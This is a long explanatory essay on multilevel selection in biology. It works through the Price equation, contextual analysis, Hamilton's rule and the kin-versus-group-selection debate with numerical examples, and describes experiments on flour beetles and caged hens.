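In a large population that mates at random, if the gene's share of all eggs and sperm is *q*, males with two copies make up *q*² of all males and leave no young. Among the fertile males, the proportion with one copy is 2*q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*²), which simplifies to 2*q*/(1 + *q*). Since 85 per cent of the effective sperm of males with one copy carry *t*, the gene's share of all sperm in the next generation is 1.7*q*/(1 + *q*). This equals *q* when *q* is 0.7, so the gene should settle at 70 per cent.

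Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that wild mice carried *t* less often than calculations of this kind predicted. They argued that the gap arose because small groups died out when their few dominant males were all sterile. Biologists have since proposed other causes. For instance, when females mate with several males, sperm from *t* carriers may fertilize fewer eggs than sperm from other males.

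Lewontin and Dunn's explanation met the critics' conditions because the groups of mice are tiny, outsiders rarely get in, and a group with only sterile males dies out within one mouse lifetime. The explanation also involves no restraint for the good of the group and no new feature that looks designed to protect groups.

### What the critics refuted

The critics showed that benefit to the group doesn't by itself explain a trait. Someone who claims that birds lay fewer eggs to save food for the population must also explain why birds that lay more don't replace them. Wynne-Edwards never gave an answer that satisfied most biologists, and his 1986 book, *Evolution through Group Selection*, met with "universal criticism", according to Egerton.

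The critics did not refute selection between groups in general, though many biologists came to believe they had. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, both sides in the 1960s expected group selection to produce adaptations of groups, so a lack of such adaptations seemed to count against the process itself. Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, complained in 1980 that biologists had jumped from the rarity of group adaptations to the conclusion that "natural selection is practically wholly genic". His complaint was fair, because the argument from subversion depends on how fast restraint declines within groups compared with how fast unrestrained groups die out. The result of that comparison can differ from one species to another, and in the 1960s hardly anyone had measured both rates.

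## How can selection between groups be measured apart from selection within them?

In the early 1970s, George Price found an equation that expresses selection within groups and selection between groups as separate terms in a sum.

An invented population of two groups, with 100 animals each, shows how to separate the two kinds of selection. The first group contains 80 altruists and the second 20, and the other animals are selfish. Every animal has 10 young, minus 1 if it is an altruist, plus 5 times the share of altruists in its group. An altruist in the first group therefore has 10 − 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 13 young. For simplicity, each animal reproduces alone, its young are of its own type and stay in its group, and the adults then die.

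| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists among the adults | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Young per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Young per selfish animal | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists among the young | 1,040 of 1,320 (78.8%) | 200 of 1,080 (18.5%) | 1,240 of 2,400 (51.7%) |

An altruist has one fewer young than a selfish neighbour in each group, so the altruists' share of each group falls. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 51.7 per cent, because most altruists live in the first group, where everyone has more young, while most selfish animals live in the second.

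*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) describes the same pattern in microbes that make a product their whole group can use. Thies and Watson's *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (2021) gives the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as an example. Some cells release molecules that gather iron for the entire colony, which takes resources those cells could have used to reproduce.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. For example, the University of California at Berkeley admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men to graduate study, but the gap vanished when statisticians looked at each department separately. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Sober and Wilson compared the rise of altruism to this case. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, considers this a poor comparison. Women's applications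 presumably did not make those departments strict, whereas the first group has more young because it contains so many altruists.

### The Price equation

To derive the equation, let *z* be a parent's trait value, which is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish animal. The average of *z* is then the share of altruists. Let *w* be the parent's relative fitness, which is its number of young divided by the average number per parent, so *w* averages 1. Let Δ*z* be the average trait value of the parent's young minus the parent's own trait value. E( ) denotes an average over all parents.

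Parents with many young count for more in the next generation, so the average trait among the young is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), which equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the parents' average gives the change:

change in E(*z*) = E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Because *w* averages 1, we can replace E(*z*) with E(*w*)E(*z*). The difference E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, or Cov(*w*, *z*) for short. It is positive when parents with a high *z* tend to have more young than average, and negative when they tend to have fewer. So:

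change in E(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The first term of the Price equation is the part of the change due to selection. The second is the part due to transmission, which is zero if offspring are on average like their parents. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the second term covers everything the first leaves out, from mutation to a new source of food.

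In the example, the average animal has 12 young and the average altruist has 12.4, so the altruists' average relative fitness is about 1.033. Half the animals are altruists, with *z* = 1, and the rest have *z* = 0, so E(*wz*) is half of 1.033, or 0.517. The covariance is 0.517 − 0.5 = 0.017, which matches the rise from 50 to 51.7 per cent. If one in fifty of the altruists' young were selfish, Δ*z* would average −0.02 for altruists, and the second term would be 0.5 × 1.033 × (−0.02), or about −0.010. The share of altruists would then rise only to 50.6 per cent.

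### From animals to groups

Nothing in the derivation requires the parents to be animals. Price showed in 1972 that the equation can also take whole groups as its units. Let *Z* be a group's share of altruists and *W* its relative fitness, which here means the average fitness of its members. Then:

change in E(*Z*) = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(*W*Δ*Z*)

The first term, now the covariance of group fitness with group trait, measures selection between groups. The second is the average change within groups, giving more weight to more productive groups.

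Members of the first group have 13.2 young on average and members of the second 10.8, so *W* is 1.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The first group's fitness is 0.1 above average and its share of altruists is 0.3 above average, and the second group is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is the average of 0.3 × 0.1 and (−0.3) × (−0.1), which is +0.030.

The share of altruists falls by 0.0121 within the first group, and multiplying by 1.1 gives −0.0133. It falls by 0.0148 within the second, and multiplying by 0.9 also gives −0.0133. The groups started out equal in size, so each counts for half, and the second term is −0.013. If their starting sizes had differed, the larger group would need more weight. Adding the first and second terms gives +0.017.

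The change inside each group is also a change in an average, so the original equation can split it into the effects of selection among the group's members and of imperfect transmission. Transmission is perfect in this example, so the −0.013 comes entirely from selection within groups. Biologists can repeat this step for genes within animals, or for groups within larger groups.

### Why the gain does not last

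The equation describes one generation at a time, and a positive sum in one generation does little to predict the sum in the next. If the two groups keep growing by the same rule and never mix, the share of altruists in the whole population climbs to about 59 per cent after eight generations. It then falls, returning to 50 per cent by about the 17th generation and continuing towards zero.

This happens because the first group outgrows the second until it makes up nearly the whole population. Little variation between groups then remains for selection to act on, while altruists still become a smaller share of the first group in every generation. With the costs and benefits in this example, altruists increase as a share of the whole population only if differences between groups account for more than a fifth of the total variation in the trait. Kin selection theorists interpret the proportion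 of variation that lies between groups as relatedness. It starts at 36 per cent but falls to about 19 per cent after eight generations.

For the gain to continue, the animals would have to leave their groups and form new ones, as Maynard Smith's mice did when they left their haystacks. The new groups would also have to differ a great deal, which requires altruists to end up mostly with other altruists. If all 2,400 young from the first generation mixed and formed new groups of 100 at random, almost every group would contain between 42 and 62 altruists. Differences between groups would make up only about 1 per cent of the variation, and altruism would decline at once.

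### An identity cannot show causes

The Price equation follows from its definitions alone, so no observation could contradict it. The mathematician Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a truism from the footballer Johan Cruyff, that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent.

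Frank agrees that the equation is a tautology, and says that as far as he knows he was the first to call it one. But he thinks that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers the football joke by pointing out that a child learning the game does need to know that the team with more goals wins. In his view the equation defines selection, and predicting its effects takes a separate model.

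Both sides seem right about different uses of the equation. The split into +0.030 and −0.013 shows how altruists can decline in every group and still increase overall. But the forecast for later generations came from the rule about how many young each animal has, which the equation does not supply.

The equation also doesn't show why the groups differed. Suppose the altruists in the example help nobody, and better pasture gives each member of the first group three more young than members of the second. Every number in the table, and therefore both terms of the equation, could stay the same, even though altruism now contributes nothing to the first group's success. Bourrat therefore insists that a biologist must add assumptions about causes before using the equation to draw any conclusions about the levels of selection. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura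 (2026) also conclude that the between-group and within-group terms do not by themselves establish at which levels selection acts.

### Contextual analysis

The between-group term can mislead even when the pastures are identical. Suppose the trait is speed instead of altruism, and that fast animals have 11 young and slow ones 9, whichever group they live in. The group with 80 fast animals has more young, so the covariance between groups is positive, even though the group makes no difference, as with the herd of deer.

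Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed a way round this problem, which they called contextual analysis. Social scientists had already used the technique to separate the effects of people's own characteristics from those of their surroundings. It gives each animal two traits, its own (*z*) and the average of its group (*Z*), and finds the numbers β₁ and β₂ that best fit the equation:

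number of young = constant + β₁*z* + β₂*Z*

β₁ is the difference that an animal's own trait makes to its number of young when the make-up of the group stays the same. β₂ is the difference that the group's make-up makes for animals of the same type. On this method, there is selection at the group level only if β₂ is not zero and the groups differ in *Z*.

In the altruism example, β₁ is −1 and β₂ is +5, matching the rule for how many young each animal has. Comparing only the two groups' averages would have given +4 instead of +5, because the group with more altruists also has more animals whose altruism reduces their own number of young.

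The method also splits the total change into two parts. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, gives the individual part as β₁ times the variance of *z* and the group part as β₂ times the variance of *Z*, with fitness measured relative to the average. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25 for the animals and 0.09 for the groups. Dividing by the average of 12 young gives −1 × 0.25/12 = −0.021 for the individual part and 5 × 0.09/12 = +0.038 for the group part. The sum is again +0.017, but the parts differ from Price's −0.013 and +0.030.

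The gap arises because the two methods treat the fitness that altruists lose differently. The first group has 60 more altruists than the second, which lowers its output. Price's method includes this loss in the difference between groups, while contextual analysis assigns the whole loss to individuals.

### Where the two methods disagree

In the altruism example, both methods show that selection between groups favours altruists and selection between individuals opposes them. In other cases, one method detects group selection and the other does not. The table shows two such cases, using the same two groups with 80 and 20 bearers of a trait.

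| What the trait does | Number of young | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the whole group at a cost to the bearer | 10 − *z* + 5*Z* | +0.030 | −0.013 | +0.038 | −0.021 |
| Helps only the bearer | 9 + 2*z* | +0.018 | +0.032 | 0 | +0.050 |
| Makes the bearer a weaker competitor in its group | 10 − *z* + *Z* | 0 | −0.016 | +0.009 | −0.025 |

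The second row shows the example with fast and slow animals. By Price's method, more than a third of the change comes from selection between groups, even though no animal's success depends on its group. Okasha argues that most biologists would see no group selection here, and that contextual analysis gives the right answer. Philosophers call such a between-group difference a cross-level by-product, because it is a side effect of selection at the lower level.

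*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, used contextual analysis instead of the Price equation because of this worry. It compared each male's fitness with his own aggression and with the average aggression in his pool, and counted as group selection only what his own aggression could not explain.

Another remedy, from Sober and Wilson, was to define an animal's group as those animals whose trait affects its fitness. If no animal's speed affects another's fitness, there are no groups with respect to speed, and so no group selection for Price's method to measure. Some definition of this kind is necessary in any case because, as Okasha notes, the algebra works just as well for groups an investigator has chosen arbitrarily. Bourrat similarly objects that contextual analysis places no limit on what can count as a group.

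In the third row, food limits each group to 1,000 young, a case biologists call soft selection. Greedy animals take more of the food than mild ones, and the trait in the table is mildness. Every group has the same output, so by Price's method all the selection is within groups. But a mild animal has 9.8 young in the group where most others are mild and only 9.2 in the group where most are greedy. Because the make-up of the group affects each member's success, contextual analysis gives a group part of +0.009.

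Critics of contextual analysis think it is plainly wrong to find selection between groups when all groups do equally well, since such selection seems to require that some do better than others. Thies and Watson argue that adding a mild animal to a group changes only how its members divide the food. Gardner goes further, arguing that the method does not capture group selection in the traditional sense at all, because it measures how groups affect the fitness of individuals and so the individual remains the unit of selection.

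Others accept the result. The biologist Charles Goodnight and his colleagues call soft selection a form of group selection because an animal's success depends on which group it belongs to. Okasha sees some merit in both answers but on balance prefers contextual analysis, because it separates the effect of the group from the effect of the individual's own trait. He was less confident in another article from the same year, *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, where he compared these two methods with a third and found none wholly satisfactory.

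Contextual analysis has more trouble when the groups are bodies and the members are genes. In an example of Okasha's that Thies and Watson discuss, each animal has two copies of a gene, which comes in versions A and B. Animals with two As produce 4 successful sperm or eggs, animals with one of each produce 3, and animals with two Bs produce 2. In the mixed animals, A gets into more than its fair share of these, as the *t* gene does in mice, and ends up in two of the three. Every copy of A then leaves two descendants and every copy of B leaves one, whichever gene it shares a body with. Contextual analysis therefore finds no selection between bodies, although some animals are twice as fertile as others. Price's method finds selection at both levels.

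Thies and Watson conclude that neither method is right in every case, because each assumes a different way that a trait affects fitness. Contextual analysis fits cases where the trait helps or harms its bearer by a fixed amount, whoever else is in the group. Price's method fits cases where the trait affects how the bearer fares against its group mates, so that one member's gain is another's loss.

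Thies and Watson illustrate the choice between contextual analysis and Price's method with water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where the males are too aggressive. If mild males would have fewer offspring whatever their rivals did, contextual analysis is appropriate. If the males on a patch compete for whatever females remain, Price's method is probably better. The same data on traits and offspring can fit both accounts, so Thies and Watson argue that only an experiment can decide between them. For instance, biologists could change a male's rivals while keeping the number of females the same, and see whether his success changed.

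This seems a better way to settle the dispute than asking which formula matches most people's intuitions about group selection. It also means a published figure for the strength of group selection is hard to interpret without knowing how the animals compete.

### Counting members or counting groups

The calculations so far have measured a group's success by the number of animals it produces, but one could also count the new groups it founds. Damuth and Heisler made this distinction in 1988, and biologists now call the two kinds of multilevel selection MLS1 and MLS2. MLS1 concerns how common different types of individual become in a population divided into groups, while MLS2 concerns how common different types of group become.

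In the altruism example, the first group produces 1,320 young and the second 1,080. If the young then split into groups of 120, the first group founds 11 new groups and the second founds 9, so the first produces both more young and more groups. But if each group's young split into ten groups, the first founds ten groups of 132 and the second ten groups of 108. In that case there is selection between groups if a group's success is measured by the number of young it produces, but not if it is measured by the number of groups it founds.

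The right measure of a group's success depends on the question. In his haystack model, Maynard Smith compared haystacks by how many mice they sent out. Wynne-Edwards's theory is about which populations die out and which found new ones, so it requires counting populations instead of individuals.

Okasha uses the distinction to defend contextual analysis against the objection that it finds group selection even where all groups do equally well. According to Lewontin's principle, selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level. This certainly holds if fitness means the number of new groups, but the two sides disagree about whether it holds if fitness means the average success of a group's members. Okasha's defence shows that his view is consistent, but it gives people who reject contextual analysis no reason to adopt it.

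Gardner wants to drop the distinction. He measures the success of any animal or group by its reproductive value, which is its expected genetic contribution to the distant future. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so the total is the same whether one adds up the values of the daughter animals or of the daughter groups. This works well in theory, but biologists would have to estimate how much each young animal or new group will contribute many generations later. Martins and Nomura think the distinction is still useful because it makes researchers say what they are trying to explain.

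Gardner also points out that some groups may have no meaningful total fitness to measure. A parasitic wasp might lay one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the brother and sister compete for food as they grow. The pair is clearly a group, but sons and daughters pass on their genes by different routes, so biologists have to compare males with males and females with females. It is then unclear how to combine the two results into a single fitness for the pair, and Gardner suggests that researchers might do better to measure something else for such mixed groups.

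## Are kin selection and group selection two processes or two descriptions of one?

We can also calculate the rise of altruism in the two-group example without comparing what the groups produce. Kin selection theorists use what an altruist loses, what the recipients gain, and how much more likely than average the recipients are to be altruists.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, William Hamilton showed that selection favours an altruistic trait when

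*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of young the altruist loses, *b* is the number others gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Giving up one offspring therefore leaves more copies of the altruist's genes in the next generation if it lets a full sibling have more than two extra offspring.

These fractions come from family trees, but more generally *r* is the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist minus the probability that a selfish animal's partner is an altruist. Suppose 40 per cent of a population has the gene for altruism, and each animal inherits one copy of either that gene or its alternative from a randomly chosen parent. Half the time, two full siblings inherit from the same parent and match. Otherwise, the second sibling has the usual 40 per cent chance of being an altruist. An altruist's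 sibling is therefore an altruist with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a selfish animal's sibling is an altruist with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The difference is 0.5 however common the gene is.

Family descent is only one cause of this association. Hamilton noted in 1975 that altruists might also end up together because they recognise each other or like the same habitat.

In the two-group example, the average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruists and the average selfish animal in one that is 32 per cent altruists, so *r* is the difference, 0.36. Each altruist adds five young to its group's total and has one fewer of its own, so *rb* − *c* = 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8. This is the difference between the average altruist's 12.4 young and the average selfish animal's 11.6. Multiplying it by the variance of the trait, 0.25, and dividing by the overall average of 12 young gives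 a rise of 0.0167 in the proportion of altruists, the same as before.

Hamilton called the quantity behind his rule inclusive fitness. It counts an animal's own offspring and adds its effects on the offspring of others, weighted by relatedness, but leaves out the extra offspring it has because of its neighbours' altruism. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show why this subtraction matters. Suppose a gene makes animals give up *c* offspring so that their full siblings have *b* more. Carriers tend to have siblings who are also carriers, so they receive *b*/2 more help than non-carriers do, and the gene spreads when *b*/2 > *c*. If we also credit a carrier with *b*/2 for the help it gives, we count the same benefit twice and wrongly conclude that altruism spreads whenever *b* > *c*.

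### The case for equivalence

Price's method split the rise in altruism into +0.030 between groups and −0.013 within them. Hamilton's rule gives the same total because of a line of algebra:

*rb* − *c* = *r*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *r*)*c*

The left side is Hamilton's version. The right side is Price's, in which the first term corresponds to selection between groups and the second to selection within them. In the example, 1.8 − 1 = 1.44 − 0.64. The two sides differ only in where they put the cost. Hamilton's version assigns all of it to the altruist, while Price's includes 36 per cent of it in the difference between groups. That share is *r*, the proportion of variation that lies between groups.

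Hamilton connected kin selection with group selection in 1975, when he used Price's equation to derive his rule for populations divided into groups. He had come to regard kinship as one of several ways groups could come to differ.

*A general model for kin selection* (Queller, 1992) extended Hamilton's rule by taking a gene's-eye view of evolution. In this version, *b* and *c* are the slopes that best fit the data on genes and offspring, so the rule holds for any population. Stuart West and Andy Gardner concluded that kin selection can explain whatever group selection explains, and that talk of group selection mostly causes confusion.

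Some defenders of group selection accept the mathematics but draw a different conclusion from it. In a 2007 passage quoted in Krupp's *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (2024), David Sloan Wilson and the entomologist E. O. Wilson agreed that inclusive fitness can describe everything biologists ever called group selection. They saw this as a reason to return to the original empirical questions. For example, Wynne-Edwards claimed that restrained populations outlast unrestrained ones, and restating that claim in terms of relatedness does not make it any truer.

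### The case for a difference

Two calculations can give the same total even when only one describes the causes correctly. Hamilton's rule handles the example with fast and slow animals better than Price's method, because *b* is zero. Okasha argues that the equivalence does not settle which description fits the causes, and that the answer varies from case to case. Krupp agrees, and holds that each trait has a proper level of selection, "the one that is causally apt".

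The two approaches may also serve different purposes. Lloyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two schools of research. One, which includes Charles Goodnight and Michael Wade, follows Sewall Wright and studies how a population is changing and how much its groups contribute. The other follows Ronald Fisher and asks which adaptations selection will produce. If a wasp species has mostly daughters, a biologist from the first school might measure how far differences between broods are shifting the sex ratio, while one from the second might work out the ratio that no mother could improve on. *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, a review of nine undergraduate textbooks, calls the approaches complementary and notes that authors often present them as rivals.

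The division into schools is rough. Martins and Nomura placed 60 of their 94 studies mainly in one school or the other, and the remaining 34 fitted both or neither. No type of mathematics belonged to only one school.

Birch distinguishes kin selection from group selection by population structure. He places populations on two scales, which measure how closely related interacting animals are and how sharply the population divides into groups. Animals that settle near their birthplace may live among relatives without forming distinct groups, and kin selection describes this case well. In the opposite case, a sharply bounded group of strangers, relatedness (*r*) is zero, so Hamilton's rule implies that costly altruism cannot spread, but behaviour that also benefits the animal itself can. Ant colonies score high on both scales. Birch therefore treats kin selection and group selection as overlapping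 regions with no sharp line between them.

This proposal seems useful because field biologists can measure both scales without first choosing an equation. It also implies that in many cases, such as ant colonies, there is no point in asking which of the two processes is at work.

Few researchers reject equivalence outright. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discussed it, 39 held that it depends on the case or the assumptions, 14 accepted it mathematically but held that the explanations differ, 12 accepted it without that reservation, and 3 rejected it. The economist Matthijs van Veelen, one of the critics, argues in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020) that not all group selection is kin selection.

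### The dispute of 2010 and 2011

In August 2010, Nature published *The evolution of eusociality*, by Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson. Eusocial insects, such as ants and honeybees, live in colonies where some members reproduce and others mostly or entirely help. Biologists regarded these helpers as the great success of Hamilton's theory. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that the theory had explained little about them and worked only under "stringent assumptions", for instance that animals interact in pairs and that effects on fitness are small and simply add up. They preferred to model the genes directly. In their model, a single gene made daughters stay at the nest and help their mother.

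In March 2011, the same journal published a reply with 137 signatories, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011). They argued that inclusive fitness theory needs none of these assumptions and is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Researchers often add assumptions to make a particular model solvable, but the signatories said this is true of any theory.

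They cited sex allocation, the way parents divide resources between sons and daughters, as evidence that inclusive fitness theory makes successful predictions. The theory had explained up to 96 per cent of the variation in sex ratios between species and up to 66 per cent within species, compared with an average of 5.4 per cent for studies in ecology and evolution. This comparison favours the theory because it sets the best results in one field against the average in others. Even so, such results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the theory had produced only "hypothetical explanations".

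Abbot and colleagues also said that the theory explains why eusociality has evolved only in lineages where females mated with one male. If a mother has a single mate, her daughter is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring (*r* = 1/2). Even a slight advantage in raising siblings then favours helping. If the mother has many mates, most of her young are half-siblings, and the advantage must be nearly twofold to favour helping.

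Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson replied that population genetics can explain sex ratios without inclusive fitness, which they called "neither useful nor necessary". They added that nobody had stated clearly what evolution is supposed to maximise. But a theory can be useful without being necessary, and many researchers had found their predictions by thinking about inclusive fitness.

The 2010 paper concluded that relatedness does not drive the evolution of eusociality, but its model assumed high relatedness throughout. In 2015, Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller allowed relatedness to vary in the same model and found that it made a large difference, which also supported the paper's critics.

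The two sides were partly talking about different things. Queller's version of Hamilton's rule is completely general because the definitions of *b* and *c* guarantee that it holds, so it cannot predict anything by itself. The successful predictions about sex ratios came from models of particular cases, with assumptions that could have been false.

### Many versions of Hamilton's rule

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, explains the long dispute by showing that the usual rule is one of many. All of these rules are general and correctly give the direction of selection, so generality is no reason to prefer the usual one.

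The difference shows up when effects on fitness don't add together. Suppose animals interact in pairs with a relatedness of 0.5. Helping reduces the helper's young by 2 and increases its partner's by 2, and if both animals help, each has an extra 1.6. If 20 per cent of the population help, a helper's partner also helps 60 per cent of the time, and a non-helper's partner helps 10 per cent of the time. On average, the interaction changes a helper's number of young by −2 + 0.6 × (2 + 1.6) = +0.16 and a non-helper's by 0.1 × 2 = +0.20, so helping declines. If 80 per cent help, the figures are +1.24 and +0.80, so helping spreads.

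The usual rule has no term for the bonus. If we fit it to these populations anyway, the bonus ends up in the cost and the benefit:

| Share of helpers | Fitted cost *c* | Fitted benefit *b* | 0.5*b* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.36 | 2.64 | −0.04 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 2.96 | +0.44 |

The signs in the last column are right, but the "cost" of helping has fallen by almost a quarter although the behaviour and its effects are the same. Van Veelen takes such shifts as a sign that the rule leaves something out. His version for this case adds a second benefit, the bonus, with its own measure of association:

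0.5 × 2 + *r′* × 1.6 > 2

Here *r′* is the chance that a helper's partner also helps, which is 0.6 in the first population and 0.9 in the second. The left side is 1.96 in the first and 2.44 in the second, so helping spreads only in the second. The cost, benefit and bonus are now the same in both populations, which differ only in their make-up. Without the bonus term, the condition reduces to the usual rule.

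Van Veelen concludes that field biologists should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and instead find out how a behaviour affects fitness, which determines which version of the rule applies to it. The rule cannot fail when its costs and benefits are fitted to data, but it can fail when they are defined by what would happen if an animal behaved differently, as he showed in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018).

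The mathematician Benjamin Allen largely agrees, but he points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025) that van Veelen's method, like the usual one, describes a change the researcher already knows about rather than forecasting it. Its advantage is that researchers can learn more from its numbers about why the change happened. A reviewer of van Veelen's paper doubted that anyone could estimate so many extra terms in wild animals, and noted that biologists usually test the theory indirectly, by checking whether cooperation increases with relatedness. Van Veelen replied that such comparisons may survive his criticism, though he finds them unambitious.

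The two sides have moved closer. The same reviewer called the paper a possible step towards "reconciliation in the inclusive fitness wars", because one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. Wild and West, who defend inclusive fitness, list adding a term for joint effects among the accepted ways to handle them. In their model, when the animals mixed less, relatives interacted more often but also competed more with each other, and cooperation became harder to sustain, so relatedness alone is a poor guide to whether cooperation will last.

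### Are levels facts or choices?

If we can describe the same change in several ways, perhaps there is no fact about the level at which selection acts. The gene's-eye view, which Dawkins made famous, can suggest this because selection at any level changes gene frequencies.

Sober and Lewontin argued in 1982 that describing selection entirely in terms of genes hides its causes. They used the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria in people with one copy and causes severe anaemia in people with two. Suppose the chances of survival are 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one and 0.2 with two. If 5 per cent of the gene copies in the population are sickle-cell and the rest are normal, a sickle-cell copy survives with probability 0.96 and a normal copy with probability 0.905. At 20 per cent, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.92, so selection now favours the normal copy. Yet the chance of survival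 for each type of person has not changed, which suggests that selection acts on the pair of genes.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied in 1988 that a gene's partner is part of its environment. A sickle-cell copy has a survival of 1 next to a normal copy and 0.2 next to another sickle-cell copy, and these numbers don't change either. They concluded that biologists can describe any selection process in terms of genes, and that there is often no fact about which of several adequate descriptions identifies the real level of selection. Frank holds a similar view about ways of splitting up a total, and calls the choice "partly a matter of taste" in a passage that Krupp quotes.

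Krupp objects that a description can be correct and still too coarse. In a population of fixed size, a gene can spread only by displacing its rivals, whether it makes animals feed their relatives or poison their competitors. If we look only at genes and their success, we can't tell altruism from spite. Krupp compares adaptations to a thermostat, which responds to the temperature of its sensor, not to whatever changed that temperature. To understand what it does, we need to know what acts on it directly. Sterelny and Kitcher could add such details to each gene's environment, but then they would be describing the same causes in different words.

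Bourrat takes the realist side. He argues that a genuine level of selection consists of functional units, roughly entities whose parts work together to do more than the sum of what each would do separately. This rules out the left halves of deer, since half a deer does nothing on its own. But if working together requires effects that don't simply add up, the test may rule out too much. In the two-group example, each altruist adds the same amount to its group's output however many other altruists there are, and some biologists see no reason to disregard group effects just because they add up.

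The answer is partly a matter of convention, because we can count the same help from the giver's side or the receiver's. But a selfish animal that moved from the second group to the first would have about 14 young instead of 11, while a slow animal would have 9 in either group. A biologist could check both predictions by moving animals, and the results would not depend on which equation she used.

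## What evidence is there of selection acting above the individual?

Moving animals between groups can show that a group affects its members' success. To find out whether selection between groups changes a population, researchers have to follow the population for several generations. In some experiments, researchers chose which groups would breed and then compared their descendants with those of unselected groups.

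### Flour beetles

In 1976 Michael Wade tested selection among populations of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. He founded many small populations, let each grow for 37 days and counted the adults. In one treatment he founded the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. He did not choose individual beetles for any trait. In the control treatment every population founded one successor, so apart from chance, only selection within populations could change the beetles.

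*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations had shrunk from over 200 adults to about 50. By choosing the largest populations each time, Wade had therefore prevented most of the decline that took place in the controls, but he had not bred populations larger than the ones he started with.

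The controls probably declined because individual beetles can benefit from harming their neighbours. Flour beetles eat eggs and pupae of their own species. A cannibal gets a meal and leaves its own young with fewer competitors, so cannibalism can spread within a population even as the population shrinks. Wade's tests showed that the treatments had diverged in cannibalism, fertility and speed of development.

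Selecting individuals does not produce the same results as selecting groups. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that individual selection did not change the size of beetle populations, whereas group selection could increase or decrease it. Similarly, Charles Goodnight found that leaf area in thale cress, a small weed, changed when he selected whole groups for it but not when he selected individual plants. Individual selection may fail because a plant can grow large leaves partly by shading its neighbours, and its offspring will then shade one another.

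These numbers are also consistent with kin selection theory. The beetles in each population descended from a few founders, so they were more alike than beetles from different populations, and a beetle that spared an egg often spared a relative's. Wade's choices among populations could have a lasting effect only if the populations differed genetically, and kin selection theorists measure such differences as relatedness.

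Relatedness is harder to apply when a group contains many species. William Swenson and his colleagues selected whole soil communities by how well plants grew in them, and got soils in which plants grew more. But a soil can change without any species evolving, because some of its microbes become more common.

### Caged hens

Hens caged together often peck one another, sometimes to death. Farmers limit the damage by trimming the hens' beaks, which can cause lasting pain. The animal geneticist William Muir tried to breed hens that would not need trimming. He put daughters of the same father together in cages of nine, and kept or rejected each family according to how the whole group performed.

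*Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín and colleagues, 2026) reports that between the second and sixth generations, the hens' mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, their average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain in eggs came from longer survival, since the hens lived about twice as long but laid only about a quarter more eggs per day survived.

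Muir compared them with unselected hens in single cages, where no other hen could peck them. In the sixth generation, 9.1 per cent of the single-caged hens died, so living with eight others no longer seemed to add to the risk of death. This control can't show whether breeding or something else made group cages safer over the years. A 1996 study by Muir and James Craig helps to rule out other causes. They compared seventh-generation hens with an unselected stock and a commercial one, and the group-selected hens had better feathers and less cannibalism.

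### Why the best layer can be a bad neighbour

Most breeders had selected hens on their own egg counts, but this can reduce egg production. Suppose each hen in a peaceful cage of nine lays 200 eggs. A bully takes more than her share of the food and lays 8 more, but each of her eight cage-mates lays 3 fewer. The bully then lays 208 eggs and the others lay 197 each, so a breeder who wants the best layers will choose her. Yet if all her descendants are bullies and share cages, each will lay 200 + 8 − 8 × 3 = 184 eggs.

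A breeder who compares whole cages avoids this mistake. A cage without bullies produces 1,800 eggs, and each bully reduces the total by 16, so the most productive cages have the fewest bullies.

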